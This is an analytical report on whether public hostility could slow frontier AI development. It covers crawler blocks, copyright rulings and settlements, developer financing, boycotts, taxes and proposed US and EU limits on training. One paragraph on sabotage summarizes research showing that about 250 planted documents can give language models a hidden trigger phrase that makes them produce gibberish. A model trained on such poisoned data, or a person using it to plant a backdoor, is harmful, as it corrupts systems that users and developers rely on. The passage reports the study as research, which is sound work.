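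Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much performance a developer loses by respecting websites' blocks on AI crawlers. They removed every site that blocked these crawlers as of January 2025 from a large collection of educational web text, which cut the tokens by 8%. They then trained small models on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. Also removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed the average (42.6%), probably because other sites repeat the news. The results were worse in medicine, where a few major publishers hold much of the best text.

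These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and their scores on one common-sense test were close to chance, so the experiment could have missed an effect that would matter in a stronger model. But the text lost is small compared with the growth in developers' needs. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 8% of the world's text would make developers run out about five weeks sooner, and losing half would make them run out about nine months sooner.

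### Copyright suits

Copyright owners whose work is already in a training set can sue. US cases depend mostly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges give the most weight to whether the copying was "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose, and whether it harmed the market for the original.

| Case | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
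| Kadrey v. Meta | US trial court, June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm |
| Getty v. Stability AI | UK High Court, November 2025 | An image model is not itself an infringing copy (under appeal) |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich court, November 2025 | Lyrics memorized by a model are unlawful copies (under appeal) |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich court, 2026 | A music company's training in the US was unlawful |
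| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | US appeals court, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool was not fair use |

The Bartz ruling showed developers how to train legally. Judge William Alsup accepted Anthropic's training and its scanning of printed books it had bought, but not its downloading of more than 7 million pirated copies. Lee (2025), in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*, called the decision a blueprint for AI companies. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training would often be illegal if authors could show that AI-written books were flooding their market.

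The ROSS decision is the first by a US appeals court and the most useful to copyright owners. ROSS had trained its tool on summaries from Westlaw, the legal research service it wanted to compete with. The court counted the loss of possible licensing fees as harm to Westlaw's owner. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that both California judges had rejected this reasoning. Chhabria thought it was circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge one. The appeals court also said that ROSS's tool could not write new text, so courts might treat chatbots differently.

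A larger test is under way in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to rule that pre-training on news articles was fair use (The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Three days earlier, the Trump administration had filed a brief supporting OpenAI, citing national security (The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The brief doesn't bind the court. In California, a judge heard arguments in October over Anthropic's use of song lyrics but did not rule that day.

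European law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. In November Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, wrote that this permission generally covers training language models. The court follows such opinions more often than not and should rule in the coming months, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026). Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article and repeat its wording to users. A ruling that followed his opinion would restrict those chatbots more than the training of the models behind them.

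The Munich rulings restrict training more. In the OpenAI case, the court held that the data-mining exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. In the Suno case, it went further and applied US law to training done in the United States. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), so the ruling may not extend to developers who obtained their copies lawfully. Getty failed partly because it could not show that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain, and it dropped its claim about training. Germany's highest civil court is due to rule on December 17 in a case about LAION, a free collection of 5.85 billion image and text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

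### What the suits cost

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The settlement equals about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

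A trial could have cost Anthropic far more than the settlement. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the books in the settlement. That is more than four times Anthropic's revenue in that half-year and might have ruined the company in 2025. But the threat came from the pirated copies, and a developer can avoid it by buying books.

Music publishers sought more than $3 billion from Anthropic in similar claims over 20,000 songs, but a judge dismissed them in November and allowed the publishers to try again, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

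Other suits have ended in licenses. Universal and Warner sued Udio, a company that generates music, and then signed deals with it. Sony is the only major label still suing Udio, and it too has said it wants licensing (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*). Owners like these object to unpaid training but are willing to sell, so their suits make AI companies pay for data but don't cut off access to it.

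### Privacy, refusal and sabotage

Privacy law lets people object to the use of data about themselves. Italy's regulator used privacy law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, but OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding privacy controls. In May 2025 a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out. It is unclear how much text such objections have removed. Each objection covers only one person's data, so an enormous number of people would have to object to make a difference.

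People who write for free can also stop contributing. In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deleted or defaced their answers after the site agreed to supply data to OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended the users, who had already granted it a permanent license to their work. The site lost far more text because people no longer needed it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. AI developers may lose more new text because people use their products than because people protest.

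A few opponents may prefer to corrupt their work so that it damages any model trained on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) showed that planted documents could teach models to produce gibberish whenever they encountered a certain phrase. About 250 documents, few enough for one determined person to publish, worked on every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

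But the sabotaged models worked normally without the phrase. Making a model worse at everything would presumably take far more bad text, and developers already filter out most of what they collect. Site owners can probably publish nonsense on their own sites legally, but someone who plants a hidden flaw in a company's product might be liable for the damage. Sabotage is therefore more likely to raise filtering and security costs than to delay a training run.

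### Substitutes for new human text

Old copies are the simplest substitute for blocked pages. Common Crawl stops collecting a site's pages once the owner blocks it, but keeps the earlier ones in its archive. Fan and colleagues also found passages from The New York Times on other sites after removing the newspaper's own site. Old copies don't include later news or research, but developers can license some of it. OpenAI has deals with News Corp, the Financial Times and others.

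Developers can also have a model rewrite text they already hold. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different data mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same text-prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and model-generated textbook-style text did worse in many areas. Synthetic text seems to help developers get more out of human text, but they still need the human text.

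Training on tasks that a program can check reduces the need for human examples in post-training. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But the underlying model had already learned from human text, and the method works best where a program can verify the answer, which is easier for whether code passes a test than for whether a legal argument is wise.

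Conversations with users are a growing source of training data that outsiders can't block. Since 2025 Anthropic has trained on consumers' chats by default. Users can opt out, but Lawenda's findings suggest that few people change a default setting. It is hard to judge how well chats replace published text, because the companies keep both the data and the results private.

### A ban on training without consent

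Besides awarding damages, US judges can order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, and The New York Times asked in its 2023 complaint for the destruction of models that contain its work. In a similar case on a smaller scale, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures in 2021. The Munich rulings would support an order to destroy a model, because a model that contains copies is itself an infringing object.

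A ban on training without a license would cover text that crawler blocks can't protect, including copies made before the blocks. Most web pages are under copyright and carry no license for training, and no developer could negotiate with millions of owners. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives some idea of what would remain. It describes 8 terabytes of text that was openly licensed or out of copyright. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023. A developer limited to such text might fall years behind, at least until it bought licenses for more.

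Before issuing such an order, a court would have to find the training unlawful, and the two California rulings on generative AI went the other way. It would also have to decide that money could not repair the harm. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. She reasoned that if other developers were paying for licenses, a court could work out what the publishers had lost. Each new licensing deal therefore makes a ban harder to win. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated files, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*, but that account mentions no order to destroy models.

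Even if a judge ordered a developer to destroy a model, the developer would probably appeal, and Congress could change the law. The developer would also keep its staff, chips and methods, so it could train a replacement in months once it had enough lawful data. The delay would depend mainly on how long it took to buy that data.

The largest developers could afford to license their training data. At the settlement's $3,000 a book, 7 million books would cost $21 billion, about 2% of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. Actual licenses might cost more or less, since the settlement paid for past piracy. Universities and small companies could not pay anything close to that, so a rule requiring consent would leave fewer organizations able to develop frontier AI. Google and Meta would have a further advantage because they already hold huge amounts of their users' writing and video. Developers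 abroad might ignore the rule, and the US Justice Department has argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

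## Could AI developers lose their funding?

Hostility to AI can raise developers' funding costs, but it probably can't cut off their funding for long. When some investors refuse to buy AI shares on moral grounds, others buy them at a slightly lower price. Developers are more vulnerable to a loss of credit, because they now borrow heavily to build data centers and expect to repay the loans from revenue they haven't earned yet. A credit crisis could stop that borrowing, and hostility to AI could make the crisis last longer.

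### What frontier AI costs and who pays

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and capefearadvisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Without a $2 billion noncash charge for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

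Anthropic then raised much more. Its November share sale grew from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion when the banks used an option to buy extra shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Investors bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*.

Large technology companies pay for much of the industry's compute with profits from advertising, shopping and software. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Some of that has little to do with AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's third-quarter capital spending went to businesses other than its cloud division.

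Investment now takes up more of those profits. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. An analyst cited in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects the four to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That spending forecast may be too low, since Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone.

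The largest data center builders are borrowing to fill a funding gap. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank expects them to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. A company that borrows, rather than investing only its own profits, can't ignore what outsiders think of the investment, because it has to persuade lenders that the public will let it finish the project.

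### How Anthropic borrowed almost $50 billion

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether a young AI company can borrow on the scale it needs. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

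Anthropic did not borrow most of this money itself. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, guarantees most of the debt.

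| Part of the chip loan | Amount | Interest rate | Guaranteed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

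Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The B loan is good evidence for this, because its lenders took the risk of an Anthropic default without a guarantee. They wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders, partly because of that risk and partly because they are repaid later. If Broadcom had refused to give its guarantee in order to protect its reputation, and the A2 lenders had then charged 8.5%, Anthropic would have paid about $660 million more a year. That is less than 1% of its $81 billion annualized revenue at the end of October.

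But nobody knows whether lenders would have offered another $24 billion at 8.5%. The study also appeared before AI shares fell in the autumn. The arrangement depends on a few rich suppliers, and Google, one of the two guarantors, had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Investors who refuse on principle

Miller expected investors to avoid AI companies for moral reasons, as many already avoid tobacco companies. Suppose 100 equally rich investors each keep 2% of their savings in one AI company, and 25 of them sell. The other 75 must now hold about 2.67% each. That exposes them to more of the company's own risks, so they want a higher expected return, and the share price falls until they get it.

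The economist Robert Merton derived the size of this effect in 1987, for stocks that some investors overlook. The same formula works for stocks they refuse:

extra return = γ × x × σ² × E / (1 − E)

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, x is the company's share of the whole market, σ is the volatility of the part of its returns that the wider market doesn't explain, and E is the share of wealth whose owners refuse the stock. The table uses γ = 2, x = 2% and σ = 40%. The price calculation assumes that investors originally wanted a return of 10% a year and expect the company's payouts to grow 5% a year.

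| Investors who refuse | Extra return the others want | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 points | 4% |
| 50% | 0.6 points | 11% |
| 90% | 5.8 points | 54% |

Even if half of all investors refused to fund an AI company, it could raise the same amount by selling about 13% more shares. Refusing to fund the entire AI sector would have a larger effect, because the remaining investors couldn't spread their risk as easily. If the sector were a fifth of the market and had a volatility of 20%, refusal by half of investors would add 1.6 percentage points to developers' cost of capital. That would hardly stop a business whose revenue grows severalfold in a year.

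The best-known evidence that moral exclusion matters is a 2009 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk of US alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks over four decades. Pension funds and similar institutions held less of these "sin stocks" than of comparable stocks, and the sin stocks returned about 3% a year more. That is roughly what the theory predicts, though the risk of lawsuits could also explain some of the extra return. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that the extra return came from ordinary features of these companies, such as high profitability, and that none of it remained once they accounted for those features.

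Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment by socially conscious investors changes a company's cost of capital. In their analysis, the effect depends on how much money those investors have, how large the targeted companies are, and how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. For US stocks, they estimated an effect of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that such investors would need to control more than 80% of all wealth to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. They also found no meaningful effect when companies joined or left an ethical stock index.

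Many people who dislike AI will still own shares in AI companies through index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they track. The research firm Intropic estimates that these funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. Even a fund manager who spoke to Raimonde about sustainable investing asked for better disclosure of water and energy use, a much milder step than excluding AI companies from a fund.

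### Investors who fear for their profits

An investor with no moral objection to AI might still sell because public hostility could make AI less profitable. This threatens funding more than selling on principle does. If a pension fund sells for moral reasons, the company's prospects are unchanged, so other investors can buy the shares at a bargain. But expected bans or delays reduce what the company is worth, so a lower share price doesn't attract buyers to replace those who sold.

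AI companies now warn investors about a public backlash. SpaceX, which owns xAI, wrote in its prospectus that restrictions, prohibitions or unrest could follow if people saw AI as too disruptive, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Anthropic wrote that opponents of data centers had become better organized across jurisdictions and that its own fame could draw them to its projects. It is adding data centers abroad partly for this reason, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

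These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills more than 90 pages. Investors bought $85.7 billion of SpaceX's shares in June despite its warning. Before the sale, analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, had told clients that canceled data centers were "sapping confidence", according to Axios, but the amount raised showed no sign of that.

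### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors took the threat more seriously after the midterms. On November 5, two days after Democrats won control of Congress and several important governorships, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 5% by early afternoon, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. An index of chipmakers fell as much as 11.2%, and the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record high, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

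Analysts blamed the election for much of that day's losses. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028. Some of that capacity could still be built, however, and Rystad expected even a long pause to leave the country with only 4% less capacity at the end of 2029.

The election was one cause among several, and no one has convincingly separated their effects. AI shares had been falling since October, though fear of the result may have contributed. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which hurt smaller companies that depend on debt, and investors doubted that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. When shares fell again later in November, The Korea Times put those doubts first and mentioned politics as an additional worry, along with turmoil in Nvidia's leadership.

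Shares of the biggest spenders, Amazon and other large cloud companies, held up on the day after the election because investors thought slower construction might restrain the companies' spending, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. They fell with the rest a day later. Still, some shareholders seem to have seen opposition to data centers as a useful limit on executives. In CBS News's *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, Stephen Dover of the asset manager Franklin Templeton similarly said that a slowdown might remove investment that would have earned poor returns. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expected projects to take longer but did not expect AI spending to collapse.

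A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but it matters when the company wants to sell new shares or convince lenders that it is sound. Two weeks after the November 5 fall, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first proposed. They rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). According to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, every other technology company had dropped out of the season's planned share sales by October, so nervous investors seem to abandon the leading developers last.

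### Boycotts and other lost customers

Boycotts have so far moved customers between AI companies. In late February 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to supply models to the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose. The boycott affected OpenAI, but the people who switched still used a frontier model. Similarly, the 2023 boycott of Bud Light cut the brand's sales by more than a quarter for months, but its drinkers bought other beers.

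A boycott of all AI would require much more of people, and there is no sign of one in usage figures, which have risen along with worry about AI. A consumer boycott would also leave most of Anthropic's revenue unaffected, because its main customers are businesses. More than 11,900 businesses each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

If business customers did leave, Anthropic's losses would grow quickly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of the company's costs are fixed. With 10% less revenue and the same costs, Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $567 million. It could afford losses of that size for years, but not the losses from a 50% fall in revenue.

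Businesses have more ordinary reasons than hostility to spend less on AI. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, many said AI had saved them less than they hoped, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Other companies are turning to open models, which anyone can download and which cost less to run. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of all AI text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

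### Taxes on AI

A tax would reach companies that a boycott can't. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

A data center tax would work much like a rise in the price of compute. As an illustration, a 5% tax on everything the four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would cost them about $36 billion. That is more than half of their recent free cash flow, so they would have to borrow more or build less. States could have a similar but smaller effect by ending their tax exemptions.

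Sanders's fund would not affect existing compute but could deter new investors. If the government took half of a company's shares without paying, the other shareholders' stakes would halve, and potential investors would wonder whether it might happen again. But a public that received half the profits might become less hostile to the companies. Neither proposal is likely to become law while President Trump can veto it.

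### Insurers, banks and builders

Some insurers have tried to limit their coverage of AI, but for financial reasons rather than out of the shame Miller expected suppliers to feel. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Such exclusions leave developers with more risk from lawsuits, but developers can cover that risk with their own cash, and data centers can still be insured against fire.

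Banks competed to manage Anthropic's share sale. The twenty-two that did together earned more than half a billion dollars, although the company told some to put no more than four bankers on the deal. Some bankers complained privately about the company's conditions, but Khaleej Times mentions no bank that turned the work down.

The possibility can't be dismissed entirely, because coal companies have been hurt by losing access to loans. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted strict policies against lending to coal companies, the companies borrowed less, found few substitutes and closed more plants. Lenders can therefore constrain a company more than shareholders can by refusing to fund it, because a borrower can't easily replace a bank that knows its business. But coal was a declining industry, and the lenders behind Anthropic's chips are mostly investment funds that want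 more such deals. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom hope to finance over 20 GW for frontier developers through 2028.

Builders have even less reason to refuse data center work. Electricians are scarce, so they are well paid for it, and some politicians who oppose data centers want to exempt union-built ones.

### Could hostility prolong a crash?

AI developers could suffer a lasting loss of funding if their lenders all lost confidence at once. The Bank of England warned in November that financing for AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, is one of its main suppliers and acts as a guarantor for its buildings. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI disappoints, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive,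 all at the same time. But the Bank of England found that the autumn's fall in share prices had done only limited damage to other markets.

Higher interest rates, weak revenue or some other cause unrelated to hostility toward AI would probably start a crash, but hostility could slow the recovery. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI share prices depend on companies building the infrastructure, keeping their access to financing and finding users. Opponents already interfere with construction, and that affects access to financing.

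The developer TeraWulf is building a data center for Anthropic at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites. The project borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, so interest on the full loan comes to about $21 million a month. The tenant, Fluidstack, starts paying rent on each building only when it receives it. If a similar project ran into a moratorium after borrowing, its owner would owe interest with no rent coming in. Lenders may accept that risk for a slightly higher rate in good times, but after a wave of defaults they might refuse to lend in any state where a pause seemed possible.

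Public hostility would also make a government rescue harder. A governor who won office by promising to halt data centers could hardly offer them loan guarantees, and members of Congress would face voters who mostly think AI is bad for society. The federal government might still decide to help for security reasons.

Even a long crash would leave most of the industry's existing compute in use. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* describes how a sudden stop in lending could force indebted companies to sell their chips cheaply. The likely buyers are large technology companies with income from other businesses, so Google and Meta could continue frontier research while smaller rivals failed. Anthropic could also continue for some time, because its cash in September and the money it raised in November add up to about $250 billion, more than three times what it owes suppliers over the next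 year.

New compute would be affected much more. Anthropic told investors that its partners build data centers and buy chips with borrowed money, and that tighter credit could delay or reduce the compute they have promised it. A developer with plenty of cash could then still be unable to get the chips it needs for its next model. Growth would resume once lenders regained confidence in future revenue, but they would be hard to convince if hostile voters had by then won laws restricting how businesses could use AI.

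## Could hostility lead to national limits on AI development?

Congress probably won't restrict the training of frontier models before 2029 unless a disaster changes many votes. Public hostility helped elect a Congress that wants to act on AI, but many of its members' proposals concern electricity bills and land, and President Trump can veto anything stronger. The most detailed plans for slowing frontier development come from people who work at frontier AI companies.

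National law matters because a developer can't avoid it by moving to another state. It can also restrict training itself, whereas a county can refuse to rezone farmland for a new data center but can't control what a company trains in its existing ones.

| Limit | What it would slow | Status in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to data center building | Growth in compute | Bills introduced in both chambers |
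| Cap on training compute | The largest training runs | Part of a bill to ban superintelligence |
| License or waiting period | The release of a model, or its use in AI research | Voluntary testing, with mandatory rules proposed |
| Liability | Risky releases, because developers would pay for the harm | Ordinary negligence and product law |

A halt to data center construction would leave existing data centers running, so frontier developers could keep training and outbid other users for more compute. A cap on the size of training runs would stop the largest runs immediately, regardless of how many data centers were available.

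### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, S. 4214, in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or high-powered server racks.

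The bill is much stricter than the pauses governors have promised, which mostly concern new projects. It would stop construction already under way. It would also ban upgrades to existing data centers, so developers couldn't get around it by expanding a campus they already own.

The halt would last until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, keep data centers from raising electricity bills and let affected communities reject them. Congress could take years to agree on all of that. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for developers to build abroad instead.

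The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supported a national moratorium. But most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea in March, according to WSOC-TV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China.

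After the midterms, Sanders repeated his call for a moratorium. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked the new House majority to make pausing AI development a priority from its first day, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed.

### A ban on superintelligence

Casar and Sanders also have a bill that targets training directly. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

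The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations. That is very low for a frontier developer. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which an older Nvidia chip can do.

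A fixed cap would also weaken as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would originally have needed nine times the capped amount. The bill's ban on superintelligence would still apply, because it depends on what a system can do, but officials would have to test systems to enforce it.

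### Testing and liability

The United States has no licensing system for frontier models, but federal officials have already held up some releases. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Miller expected prosecutors to find existing statutes to use against AI once the public thought it was evil. Officials used existing law in these cases, but they were responding to the models' capabilities rather than to public hostility. They also restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones.

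In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a year of maximum fines for one violation would equal about two days of sales. Such a law could reveal dangerous practices but would hardly delay a well-run training project.

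Democrats also plan to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to UNN's *Democrats plan to introduce numerous AI bills* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Liability might make developers test longer before a release. But it works poorly for the worst risks because nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, as the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out.

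### Attempts to override state laws

National law could also protect developers from hostility. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies have sought preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The Senate rejected a broad version 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). After failing twice to attach preemption to unrelated bills, supporters tried again in March 2026 with a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

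The administration has also tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 with one that required less testing, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The suits may have encouraged the change.

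Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have put a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies build AI. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would only bar new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it wouldn't affect state limits on data centers. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand even in those areas.

The European Union has gone further than the United States by making rules for frontier models mandatory. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. But developers need no permission to start training, and the Act sets no maximum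 size for a training run. Sanders and Casar would reportedly impose a pause at the same threshold where the Act only adds duties.

### Proposals from inside the industry

AI company employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

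Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on November 30 with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
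- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

The waiting period would delay development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using older models. Suppose they could build a new model's successor in six months using the new model, but would work only two-thirds as fast with an older one. During a 90-day wait, they would complete work that would take two months with the new model. They would then need four more months with the new model, so the successor would be one month late.

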